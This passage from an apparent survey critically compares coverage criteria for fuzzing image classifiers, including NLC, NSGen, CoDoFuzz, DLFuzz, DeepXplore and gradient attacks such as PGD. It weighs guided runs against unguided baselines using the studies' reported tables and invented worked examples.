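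Zhang and colleagues counted 1,898 failing images out of 6,000 produced by CAGFuzz, and 1,319 out of the same number produced by DeepHunter's eight transformations. DeepHunter's code wasn't available, so they used these transformations in place of the whole tool. The comparison is therefore mainly between two ways of altering images. It also leaves out the computation needed to train CAGFuzz's generator.

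Coverage in the same experiments corresponded poorly to the number of failures. The fast gradient sign method did not change neuron coverage on any of the three digit classifiers, yet 162 of its 2,000 MNIST images failed. DeepHunter's transformations reached higher coverage than CAGFuzz on two of those classifiers but produced fewer failures on MNIST (670 against 894).

### A criterion that sees the answer

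The NSGen experiment has the best controls of the three because it used the same set of mutations for every criterion. Huang and colleagues tested three network designs on four image datasets and report that NSGen triggered 21.4% to 61.2% more faults than NLC, which they consider the best existing criterion. They count each failing image as a fault, so several faults can have the same cause.

TensorFuzz's distance criterion, not NLC, triggered the most faults of any baseline on nine of the twelve pairs of network and dataset. NSGen's lead over the best baseline for each pair ranges from 3.6% to 60%. The distance criterion did very badly on the other three pairs, all with CIFAR-10. With ResNet50, it kept 84 images and found 55 failures on CIFAR-10, but kept 9,999 images and found 9,320 failures on CIFAR-100. The settings alone could explain most of that difference.

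A more serious doubt concerns how NSGen decides which mutants to keep. It describes an image by its influential neurons and the class the network predicts, so a mutation that changes the predicted class also changes the description, which makes the mutant more likely to be kept. A changed prediction also counts as a failure. Huang and colleagues appear to count faults only among the mutants that each criterion keeps, so NSGen could score well by keeping more of the failures it produces, without producing more of them. Counting failures among all the mutants tried would show whether NSGen produces more.

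An unguided run with this oracle might also do quite well. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, NLC kept all 10,000 of its mutants, as one kind of unguided fuzzer would, and half of them failed. At failure rates this high, guidance can help only a little.

The ranking changes when the fuzzers are compared by time per failure. NLC needed less than a second per failing image on every dataset, while NSGen averaged 1.3 seconds on ResNet50 and came third. NSGen's larger totals come from runs of up to 10,000 iterations, regardless of how long each iteration took within the six-hour limit. Based on Huang and colleagues' own measurements, NLC, the older criterion, is the better choice for a tester with a fixed amount of computing time.

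## Experiments that remove or swap the guidance

Four experiments on image models change or remove the coverage criterion while keeping the rest of the fuzzer nearly fixed. Two of them include a condition without coverage guidance, but neither reports how many failures guided and unguided search find with the same amount of computation.

### Coverage as a filter on failures

*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) compares tests with and without coverage on YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, using photographs of crowds. The network was scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100% and falls when the network misses people or draws boxes where there is nobody. A mutated image counted as a failure if the network's score on it was at most 60% of its score on the original, or 30% in a stricter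 version. In the arms with coverage, the mutated image also had to reach higher coverage than the original.

They set aside 5,000 images for testing and proceeded in three steps:

1. Draw 1,000 images at random, alter their brightness, contrast, sharpness and position, and collect the failures. Do this three times.
2. Mutate all the failing images again, in five more rounds, and collect the new failures.
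3. Add the failures to the 10,000 training images and retrain the network.

In a second set of runs, Pavlitskaya and colleagues skipped step 2 and used adversarial images instead of the natural mutations. For each kind of image, they retrained eight networks on failures that met a coverage condition (neuron coverage, boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage, or the last two together) and two on failures that did not have to meet one.

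In step 1, the coverage condition only removes some of the failures that the other arm would have kept from the same mutated images. It also compares each mutant with its own original, not with everything the network has seen so far. If the original activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 and the mutant activates only neurons 4 and 5, the mutant fails the condition because it has fewer active neurons, even though both are new. The experiment therefore tests whether this filter picks more useful failures, a narrower question than whether coverage helps a fuzzer find them.

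The table gives the average improvement in score after retraining, as a percentage of the original network's score.

| Test images | Natural mutations, with coverage | Natural mutations, without | Adversarial images, with coverage | Adversarial images, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 26.29 | 25.93 | 26.35 | 27.16 |
| Adversarial | 60.25 | 63.46 | 63.50 | 67.19 |
| Corrupted (noise, blur and similar) | 36.71 | 39.34 | 35.93 | 36.38 |

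The networks retrained without a coverage condition did better in five of the six comparisons, but the differences are small. The original network scored 28.71% on adversarial images, so improvements of 63.46% and 60.25% bring it to about 46.9% and 46.0%. The two networks behind the 63.46% average differed by ten points, three times the gap between the groups retrained with and without the condition. Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that coverage helps. Their results support that conclusion but don't show that coverage does harm. The coverage condition may have left fewer failing images to learn from, and the published tables don't give the number of failures in each group.

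Their measurements also suggest that the filter might not help because images this network handles badly don't generally activate more of its neurons. Corrupted images lowered the original network's score from 43.45% to 25.32% but produced slightly lower neuron coverage than the unaltered images at all three thresholds (56.10% against 56.44% at a threshold of 0.5).

### A criterion based on how neurons vary together

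Yuan, Pang and Wang report the other experiment with an unguided arm in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). They argue that neurons in a layer work jointly, so a criterion shouldn't check each one separately against a threshold. Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely a layer's activations spread and how strongly they vary together.

The covariance of two neurons is the average, over all test inputs, of the product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive if the neurons tend to rise and fall together. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer l with m neurons,

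NLC_l = (1/m²) × Σ_i Σ_j |cov(n_i, n_j)|

and the network's NLC is the sum over its layers. The criterion has no threshold or number of sections to set, and the fuzzer can update it without going back over earlier inputs. The matrix of covariances has m² entries, though, so each update to a layer of 1,000 neurons involves a million numbers.

An invented example shows what the formula favours. A layer has two neurons, and the fuzzer starts with two inputs, whose activations are (0, 0) and (2, 2).

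| Inputs | Variance of each neuron | Covariance | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same and (0, 2) | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| The same and (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The added inputs produce two new combinations of activations in the layer, and NLC falls by half. TensorFuzz would keep both inputs for any distance threshold L below 2.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a coverage measure should never fall when a tester adds tests. In their example, one neuron has activations of 10 and −10 on two inputs, so the variance is 100. Adding inputs with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, though the larger test set is no worse.

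Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and chose to update the value only when it rises. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the inputs with 5 and −5 come first, the variance rises from 25 to 62.5. If they come last, the rule ignores them and the variance stays at 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the standard test images 20 times for each of six pairs of network and dataset. The gap between the highest and lowest NLC ranged from 0.84% to 10.42%.

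Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so a measure meant to cover all layers mostly reflects the last one. They suggest replacing the sum of absolute covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which for two neurons is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. In the invented example, the determinant rises from 0 to 0.59 to 1 as the new combinations are added. It takes more computation, and they acknowledge that it wouldn't solve the other problems.

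These flaws matter less in a fuzzer than in a report on how thoroughly someone has tested a network. Under almost any criterion, including TensorFuzz's, a fuzzer's corpus depends on the order of its mutants. The last layer's weight in the total matters more in practice. In a classifier, this layer normally produces the class scores, so the total mainly tracks the same numbers as TensorFuzz does when its user chooses the logits.

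### A random arm with fewer checks

Yuan and colleagues then used NLC and the older criteria to guide the same fuzzer. They ran it on three network designs, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, with 1,000 randomly chosen test images as seeds. In each iteration, the fuzzer picked a seed and tried up to 50 mutations, such as blurring, rotating or restyling the image. It kept the first mutant that passed a validity check and raised the criterion's value. A run ended after 10,000 iterations or six hours.

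In the reported results for ResNet50 on both datasets, NLC led to more failures and a higher share of failing images than random mutation or any other criterion. k-multisection coverage and the two boundary criteria did particularly poorly.

Kim and colleagues criticize only the other experiments and call this one "properly-designed". That description fits its comparison of criteria, since every criterion is used with the same mutations and checks. But the random arm drops both the validity check and the coverage check, so it keeps the first mutant of every iteration, valid or not. This affects the comparison with random search in two opposite ways.

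Without the validity check, changes can pile up until an image is unrecognizable, and such images will often count as failures. This should raise the random arm's failure count, so NLC's lead is more impressive than it would be against a stricter baseline. But the random arm also makes only one mutant per iteration, or 10,000 in a full run, while a guided run can make up to 500,000. A fairer random arm would keep mutants at random, with the same validity check and as many tries as the guided run.

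The missing check also undermines a comparison of how natural the images look. Yuan and colleagues present NLC's more natural-looking failures as an advantage, but the validity check alone could explain that advantage over random mutation.

In the original implementations of the older criteria, fuzzers spent more than 80% of their time calculating coverage. Each guided test therefore took at least five times as long as an unguided one, and by the break-even rule it had to be at least five times as productive. Yuan and colleagues made the calculations over 100 times faster by rewriting them as matrix operations, which graphics processors handle well. If coverage had taken exactly 80% of the time, a 100-fold speed-up would reduce the overhead to 4% of an unguided test's time. Distance-based surprise coverage remained so slow that the fuzzer could mutate images only a few times in six hours.

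### What the criteria count as new

Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues may help explain why k-multisection coverage guides a fuzzer badly. They made 10,000 noisy copies of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then compared how much the copies and the 10,000 real test images each added to the coverage of the training data. On ResNet50, with ten sections per neuron, the real images added 8.89 percentage points and the noisy copies added 40.01. A fuzzer that follows this criterion can therefore raise coverage a great deal by adding noise to a few photographs. Under NLC, the real images added more than the copies, 1.03 compared with 0.05.

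Yuan and colleagues assume that a good criterion must rank the real images higher because they are more diverse. Kim and colleagues reply that noisy copies may be diverse in how the network responds to them. They offer some evidence, having found that noisy copies of 100 random images produced a distribution of neuron activations close to that of the full test set. For a fuzzer, the more useful test would be to mutate the images that each criterion ranks higher and check whether this leads to failures.

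### Guidance from the network's output alone

*Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2024) introduces CoDoFuzz, a fuzzer whose coverage criterion uses only the network's predicted class and the probability assigned to it. The paper compares this criterion with ten others inside DeepHunter's loop, but not with an unguided run.

The criterion uses a table with one row per class and one column per band of probability. If there are ten bands and the network labels a mutated picture of a ship "truck" with probability 0.689, the mutant goes into the "truck" row and the column for 0.6 to 0.7. Each cell accepts a limited number of mutants, and the fuzzer discards any others once the cell is full.

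For the datasets with ten classes, Gupta and colleagues used 100 probability bands and a limit of ten mutants per cell. For example, once the fuzzer has kept ten images that the network classifies as cats with a probability between 0.99 and 1, it rejects any more in that cell. Correct predictions usually have high confidence, so the high-confidence cells fill early. From then on, the fuzzer keeps mainly mutants classified with lower confidence, which are more often misclassified.

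Gupta and colleagues ran each criterion five times on each of six datasets, with a new set of 1,000 seeds each time. Each run lasted up to 10,000 iterations or six hours. All criteria used the same seeds and mutations. Besides MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, the datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The table shows the average number of misclassified images that each fuzzer kept, for seven of the eleven criteria.

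| Criterion | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class and probability | 1,487 | 2,384 | 2,425 | 2,496 | 3,704 | 5,206 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 612 | 1,635 | 1,992 | 1,075 | 2,598 | 3,013 |
| TensorFuzz's distance | 459 | 1,494 | 525 | 1,756 | 2,762 | 3,143 |
| NLC | 477 | 1,230 | 322 | 1,021 | 2,029 | 2,743 |
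| k-multisection coverage | 50 | 190 | 348 | 886 | 2,035 | 3,024 |
| Top-k patterns | 842 | 2,227 | 283 | 856 | 1,930 | 2,947 |
| Neuron coverage | 1 | 2 | 213 | 62 | 146 | 286 |

The output-based criterion ranks first on every dataset. As with NSGen, though, the counts include only the mutants that each fuzzer kept. Neuron coverage may have scored 1 on MNIST because it kept almost nothing, not because its mutants rarely failed. The output-based criterion may lead partly because it keeps more of the failures from a similar stream of mutants. It could also produce more failures, since the fuzzer goes on to mutate the low-confidence images it has kept.

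The top-k row of the table probably comes close to an unguided run. Gupta and colleagues set k to 10. With the same setting, Yuan and colleagues found that all 100,000 noisy copies of 100 CIFAR-10 images produced a new top-k pattern on each of their three networks. If the networks Gupta and colleagues used behaved similarly, the top-k fuzzer kept nearly every valid mutant, as a simple unguided fuzzer with a validity check would.

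Compared with that row, the output-based criterion kept from 1.07 times as many failures (on Fashion-MNIST) to 8.6 times as many (on SVHN). This is the best sign in these experiments that some kind of guidance can beat keeping everything. The criterion also needs hardly any extra computation, because the oracle already requires the network's prediction, so even a small gain per test would be worthwhile.

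NLC and k-multisection coverage look much weaker by the same standard. On the four larger networks, their counts range from 7% below to 23% above those for top-k patterns. Both criteria may also have accepted nearly every mutant, as NLC did in one of Huang and colleagues' fuzzing runs, where it kept all 10,000. A deep network has dozens of layers, so if a mutant counts as new whenever it raises the value for any layer, few mutants will be rejected.

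These results also conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding that NLC guides fuzzing best. Fuzzing with TensorFuzz's distance criterion kept more failures than fuzzing with NLC on five of the six datasets, even though Gupta and colleagues took the settings for the older criteria from Yuan and colleagues' setup. The two studies used different networks and mutations, and the ranking of criteria apparently depends on such details.

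More failures didn't always mean more kinds of failure. Gupta and colleagues counted the distinct pairs of correct and predicted class among the failures. On CIFAR-10, where 90 pairs are possible, their criterion kept 42% more failures than TensorFuzz's distance but covered 83 pairs, compared with 84 for TensorFuzz's. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, their criterion covered 1,059 pairs, compared with 891.

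Gupta and colleagues also retrained networks on the images from three of the criteria and tested them on 10,000 images from random fuzzing. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 92.16% to 98.45% with their own criterion and to 98.32% with TensorFuzz's distance. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 91.71% to 93.70% and 93.76%, respectively. The differences between the two criteria are well within the variation between runs. They could have added the missing unguided arm by also retraining a network on images from the random fuzzer, which they already had for producing the test images.

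### Seven criteria with similar results and very different costs

In *FuzzInsight*, the largest experiment of this kind, Vekariya and colleagues combined seven criteria with three rules for choosing seeds. All 21 configurations were guided. They ran each one on the datasets MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Each run started from every test image that the network classified correctly and lasted up to 15,000 iterations.

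The seven criteria include the familiar neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and boundary coverage. The other four use only the network's final layer. Three of these are forms of surprise coverage, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much a class's activations normally vary. The fourth, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), measures how far an input lies from the average activations of its correct class.

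With these last four, the fuzzer keeps a mutant if it scores higher than its parent, regardless of whether the mutant resembles anything already encountered. An LSCD-guided run therefore pushes each image step by step away from its correct class, which is closer to shrinking the classifier's margin than to exploring unfamiliar states.

The criteria differed enormously in running time. The times below are averages over the four datasets.

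| Criterion | Time per run | Multiple of the fastest | Failure rate above which guidance can't win |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSCD | 128 minutes | 1 | not known |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 148 minutes | 1.16 | 86% |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 152 minutes | 1.19 | 84% |
| Neuron coverage | 18.6 hours | 8.7 | 11% |
| k-multisection coverage | 52.5 hours | 24.6 | 4% |

The last column applies the break-even rule. An unguided run would create and classify mutants in the same way but skip the coverage calculation, so it should take no longer than the fastest guided run. A k-multisection run therefore took at least 24.6 times as long as an unguided run would have. If more than about 4% of unguided mutants fail, k-multisection can't find more failing images than an unguided run in the same time.

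The gap was wider for CIFAR-100, where the LSCD run took 126 minutes and the k-multisection run took six and a half days, 74 times as long. That puts the limit at 1.3%. The fuzzers collected 923,289 failing images on this dataset. If these come from all 21 runs, each iteration yielded about three, so about 15% of mutants failed even if each iteration tried 20. An unguided fuzzer with a failure rate anywhere near 15% would easily beat k-multisection guidance.

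These run times partly depend on the implementation. Vekariya and colleagues argue that better hardware would not change the ranking of the criteria, but a better implementation might. If coverage calculation takes up all but the first 128 minutes of an average k-multisection run, and matrix operations made it 100 times faster, as they did for Yuan and colleagues, the run would take about 158 minutes. Guided tests would then need to be only about 1.2 times as productive as unguided ones to make up for the extra time.

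Faster code would help only if the criterion also guides the fuzzer toward useful inputs, and the coverage results give reason to doubt that it does. Vekariya and colleagues measured each criterion on the failing images from every run. The next table compares runs guided by the measured criterion with runs guided by LSCD.

| Dataset | Neuron coverage, guided by itself | Neuron coverage, guided by LSCD | k-multisection, guided by itself | k-multisection, guided by LSCD |
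|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74.57% | 75.84% | 80.20% | 80.87% |
| SVHN | 76.48% | 81.14% | 85.15% | 88.66% |
| GTSRB | 81.78% | 85.57% | 84.83% | 87.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.10% | 66.21% | 75.83% | 79.83% |

On all four datasets, the failing images reached higher neuron coverage when the fuzzer followed LSCD than when it followed neuron coverage itself, and the same was true of k-multisection coverage. The LSCD runs may have produced more failing images, which alone would raise coverage. Still, if the fuzzer can raise a criterion more by following a different one, the criterion probably has little influence on the search. Coverage may rise mainly because the fuzzer keeps adding fog, blur and noise, which it would also do without guidance.

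### Retraining gains and the missing unguided run

To see whether the failures were useful, Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on the failing images from one criterion and tested it on failing images from other criteria. Average accuracy rose from 2.82% to 80.36%. The gains were so similar across criteria that the researchers report averages over all seven and conclude that the choice of criterion has limited influence on the result.

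The gains may be overstated, because all the runs started from the same test images and used the same kinds of mutation. A network retrained on one criterion's failures has probably seen other versions of the same photographs, with their correct labels. The check that retraining doesn't harm ordinary accuracy has a similar problem. Vekariya and colleagues treat the original test set as independent, but the failing images are altered copies of images in it, which may help to explain why accuracy on the CIFAR-100 test set rose by more than three percentage points. The overlap is similar for every criterion, so it doesn't obviously favour one over another.

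Near-identical results from seven criteria could mean that all seven improve on unguided mutation by about the same amount, or that none improves on it. Determining which is true requires an unguided run for comparison.

### The choice of seeds

Changing the rule for choosing seeds made a much larger difference. Vekariya and colleagues measured the share of original images from which each fuzzer produced at least one failure. The share averaged 7% with TensorFuzz's rule, which favours recently added seeds. It was 65% with DeepHunter's rule, which favours seeds it has mutated less often, and 78% with Equalized Sampling, which limits the number of mutations per original image.

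If a fuzzer picked an original image uniformly at random in each of 15,000 iterations, it would pick about 78% of the MNIST seeds at least once, 46% of those for SVHN, 70% for GTSRB and 87% for CIFAR-100, an average of 70%. Some of these images would yield no failures, so the figure comparable to those above would be lower. A purely random choice might still come close to DeepHunter's rule, and it would do much better than TensorFuzz's.

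The number of iterations also limits the results for SVHN, where DeepHunter's rule and Equalized Sampling both reached about 48%. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many of the seeds failed to trigger new coverage. But there were 24,166 SVHN seeds, so a fuzzer that picks one per iteration can try at most 62% of them in 15,000 iterations.

The seed rule also affected the results of retraining. On CIFAR-100, retraining on failures found with Equalized Sampling raised accuracy on fuzzed images by 84 percentage points, compared with 77 for DeepHunter's rule and 24 for TensorFuzz's. The networks retrained on failures from TensorFuzz's rule also lost 43 points of accuracy on the ordinary test images, probably because those failures came from so few photographs.

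The starting images, or seeds, can also affect a fuzzer's results. Gupta and colleagues drew new seeds for each of their five runs, and for some criteria the results varied widely. Fuzzing guided by distance-based surprise coverage kept an average of 1,455 failures on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 250, and 271 on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 94. Results for their own criterion varied by about 4% or less. Part of this variation comes from the random mutations, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the seeds. A single run could easily rank two of the less stable criteria in the wrong order.

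Vekariya and colleagues conclude that coverage is effective only with a suitable rule for choosing seeds. Their results are equally consistent with the seed rule accounting for the whole effect and coverage adding nothing. Equalized Sampling doesn't need coverage, so they could test this by running it with a fuzzer that keeps mutants at random. Based on their running times, the test would take about two hours per dataset.

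## Fuzzers that use gradients, and how they compare with plain gradient attacks

DeepXplore, DLFuzz and the later tool ADAPT use a network's derivatives to choose how to change an image, as plain gradient attacks do, but they add a coverage goal to the calculation. Comparing them with plain attacks, or with versions without the coverage goal, can show whether the goal helps.

### How a gradient attack changes an image

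Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures its errors. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. For each pixel, the gradient gives how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the image, y its label, f the network and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves up or down by ε.

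Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, it continues until the attack succeeds or time runs out. The usual version works like this:

1. Add a small random change to the image.
2. Run the network forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient.
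3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now further than ε from its original value, move it back to that limit. Do the same for values outside the valid range.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, return to step 2.

An invented example uses an image with three pixels and a classifier whose margin is 3x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃ + 0.78. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack uses a step size of 0.04 and a limit ε of 0.06, with no random start.

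| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| After one step | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| After two steps | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

Uniform random noise within the same limits would change the label about once in 1,100 tries. With thousands of pixels, the chance is usually far smaller. Unlike this formula, a real network is nonlinear, so PGD recalculates the gradient after each step.

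The Carlini and Wagner attack (CW) has no fixed limit on the size of the change. It searches for the smallest change that makes the network get the image wrong.

These attacks keep no corpus and treat each image separately, so they can expose the same weakness in a thousand images without recording the repetition.

### DeepXplore's objective

Pei and colleagues designed DeepXplore with this repetition in mind. They argue that a search for disagreements alone might keep finding different signs of one underlying cause, while high neuron coverage alone might not produce many errors. DeepXplore therefore pursues both goals at once. It takes several networks built for the same task and an image that they all assign to class c, picks one network j at random, and changes the image to increase

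Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ × f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the activation of neuron n, chosen at random from those that no earlier test has activated. The first two terms favor inputs that change network j's answer while keeping the other networks' answers as they were. The last term favors inputs that activate neuron n.

If three networks each give "car" a probability of 0.90 and λ₁ is 1, the first two terms add up to 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.90. If a change lowers network j to 0.20 but the other two only to 0.85 and 0.80, the sum rises to 1.45.

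DeepXplore repeats the gradient step until the networks disagree. Before each step, it adjusts the gradient so that the image stays valid, for example by keeping pixel values between 0 and 255 or changing only part of the image. When the networks disagree, it saves the image, records which neurons the image activated, and moves on to the next seed. It stops when coverage reaches the user's target.

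DeepXplore uses coverage to help choose the direction in which it changes each image, whereas TensorFuzz and DeepHunter use coverage to choose which mutants to keep.

### DLFuzz's objective and one worked update

DLFuzz, by Guo, Jiang and colleagues, needs only one network. Its objective is

Σ cᵢ − c + λ × Σ nᵢ

where c is the network's confidence in its original label, the cᵢ are its confidences in the k next most likely labels, and the nᵢ are the activations of m selected neurons. By default, k is 4 and m is 10. DLFuzz has four strategies for selecting neurons:

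1. Neurons that earlier tests have activated often.
2. Neurons that earlier tests have activated rarely.
3. Neurons with the largest weights, which may have more influence on other neurons.
4. Neurons just above or below the activation threshold, which are easiest to switch.

An invented example with one rival label, one selected neuron and three pixels shows how λ affects a step. Each entry is the rate at which a quantity rises as the pixel gets brighter.

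| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival label | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Original label | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Selected neuron | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Whole objective, λ = 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Whole objective, λ = 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose DLFuzz keeps only the signs and moves each pixel by 0.01. With λ at 0, it brightens pixel 1 and darkens the other two, and the rival label gains 0.008 on the original. With λ at 1, it darkens the first two pixels and brightens the third. The neuron's activation rises by 0.013, but the rival label loses 0.004. The coverage term has turned a step towards a failure into a step away from one. (In other cases, the two goals may point the same way.)

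By default, DLFuzz takes up to three steps before it recalculates the gradient. It keeps an altered image as a new seed if it raises neuron coverage enough and is still close to the original. The required gain in coverage falls during the run because new coverage gets harder to find. When the label changes, DLFuzz saves the image as a failure and stops working on that seed.

Guo and colleagues tried all four strategies on two networks and found that they raised coverage by similar amounts, with strategy 1 perhaps slightly ahead. This is surprising because strategy 1 aims at neurons that earlier tests have already covered, so raising their activations can't directly add to neuron coverage. Strategies 1 and 2 also make nearly opposite choices. If both work equally well, the extra coverage may come mostly from changing the image at all, and much less from which neurons are chosen.

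### DLFuzz against DeepXplore

Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on the three MNIST and three ImageNet classifiers from the DeepXplore experiments, starting from 20 randomly chosen images per network. On average, DLFuzz generated 338.59% more adversarial inputs with 89.82% smaller perturbations, reached 2.86% higher neuron coverage, and took 20.11% less time per adversarial input.

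The difference in time varied widely between networks. DLFuzz took between 10% and 21% less time on the MNIST networks and about two thirds less on VGG-16 and VGG-19, but 59% more on ResNet50. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the time needed to select neurons in ResNet50, which has 94,056 of them. If an adversarial input for ResNet50 would take as long as one for VGG-16 without neuron selection, then selection accounts for nearly 80% of the time on ResNet50, and removing it would make DLFuzz almost five times as fast there.

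DLFuzz probably found more failures than DeepXplore largely because it can get several from one image. DeepXplore leaves a seed as soon as the networks disagree, and it produced exactly 20 failures from 20 MNIST images, while DLFuzz produced 47 on LeNet-1. The tools also use different oracles, as DeepXplore has to make networks disagree, whereas DLFuzz only has to change one network's answer.

None of this shows what the coverage term contributes, because both tools have one. The comparison could come out the same way if the term were useless or harmful in both. Guo and colleagues don't report running DLFuzz with λ at 0, which would remove the term and leave the rest of the objective intact. Even then, DLFuzz would still use coverage to decide which images to keep as seeds, so a full test would also need to keep seeds at random.

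Guo and colleagues also retrained three MNIST networks with 114 of the adversarial images and improved their accuracy by up to 1.8%. Retraining with adversarial images from an attack with no coverage term might have improved accuracy as much.

### Taking the coverage term out

DeepXplore found more disagreements between networks when Pei and colleagues switched off its coverage goal. This fits their description of λ₂, the weight on that goal. Lowering it produces more images on which the networks disagree, while raising it covers more neurons.

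Li, Ma and colleagues reach a similar view in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They think the faults credited to high coverage more likely come from the part of the search that aims at misclassification.

ADAPT removes the class term instead. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that changes an image only to raise the activations of ten selected neurons. The gradient has no term for the correct class or a rival class, so any failures are a by-product of raising those activations.

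ADAPT's contribution is to learn which neurons to push. It describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as its position in the network, the type of its layer, the size of its weights and how often tests have activated it. A strategy is a list of 29 numbers, one per feature, and a neuron's score is the sum of the numbers for the features it has. For example, if a strategy gives 0.8 to neurons that no test has activated and −0.3 to neurons in a convolution layer, a neuron with only those two features scores 0.5. ADAPT then works in rounds:

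1. Create a set of random strategies, with each number between −1 and 1.
2. Run the gradient search with each strategy, and record what it covers.
3. Pick out the strategies that together covered the most.
4. Combine them into new strategies, and return to step 2.

Lee and colleagues compared ADAPT with five existing techniques on four networks with two coverage criteria. On average, ADAPT was three times as effective at raising coverage and six times as effective at finding varied adversarial inputs, and it did best on both measures in every setting.

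ADAPT learns only from coverage and still finds more failures, which is some of the better evidence that coverage and failures can rise together. It doesn't show that the coverage caused the failures. A strategy that finds influential neurons will change the network's activations a great deal with a small change to the image, which should both raise coverage and disturb the answer. One useful comparison would keep ADAPT's learning but reward each strategy for the failures it found. Another would give the same time to PGD, which searches directly for a wrong answer.

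Lee and colleagues also found that neuron selection can make a search worse. DLFuzz with top-k neuron coverage did well on LeNet-5 but did worse than a naive random approach on ResNet-50.

### Adding a coverage term to standard attacks

The most direct experiment starts with ordinary attacks and adds coverage to them. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, extended PGD and CW with a term that penalizes uneven activations within a layer. The extended CW attack looks for the change δ that minimizes

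α × L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖ + λ × Σ_l div(out_l(x + δ), U)

The first term is low when the network h gives a wrong answer, and the second keeps the change small. The third compares the activations of each targeted layer l with U, a uniform distribution. This term is high when one neuron accounts for most of a layer's activation and falls as other neurons become more active, which tends to raise neuron coverage.

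Harel-Canada and colleagues tested four MNIST networks, two CIFAR-10 networks and two networks that predict steering angles. They generated 2,095 test sets, each from 100 images, and varied the weight λ, the targeted layer and the settings of each attack. At an activation threshold of 0.2, average neuron coverage was 17% higher in relative terms than on the original images, and much higher in some test sets.

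The share of images on which the attack succeeded fell steadily as λ rose.

| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

This is the λ = 0 comparison that the DLFuzz experiments lack, and coverage does badly in it. At best, a tester who added the coverage term would have used more computation and found fewer failures. About 23% of the test sets had a 100% success rate, so the term doesn't always lower the success rate.

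The experiment is weaker evidence that coverage in particular does harm, because any additional goal competes with the attack for the same small change to the image. A term that pushed each layer towards a random pattern of activations might have lowered success just as much, but Harel-Canada and colleagues didn't include one. Their term also favours evenly spread activations, which aren't quite the same as high coverage. It draws every neuron towards the average, which can pull strongly active neurons below a high threshold. On one of the steering networks, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 16% lower than on the original images.

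Harel-Canada and colleagues also calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack success, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. The correlations are harder to interpret than the table because the test sets differed in several ways at once. A larger limit on pixel changes could raise both coverage and success, while a larger λ could raise one and lower the other.

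### Less natural images

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how natural the images looked, because a failure on an image that no camera would produce may not matter much. They used two measures, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The Inception Score is high when a separate network clearly recognizes each image and identifies many kinds of object across the set. FID compares the features of two sets of images and is low when those features are similar. The researchers left out MNIST because neither measure suits digits.

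Of 64 correlations across the two measures, 44 linked higher coverage to less natural images, and only one strongly linked it to more natural ones. Eight of the 32 FID correlations were negative, though none was strong, so Harel-Canada and colleagues overstate their results when they write that raising coverage invariably raises FID. More than half of the results for PGD were not statistically significant, probably because its fixed limit kept the images from differing much.

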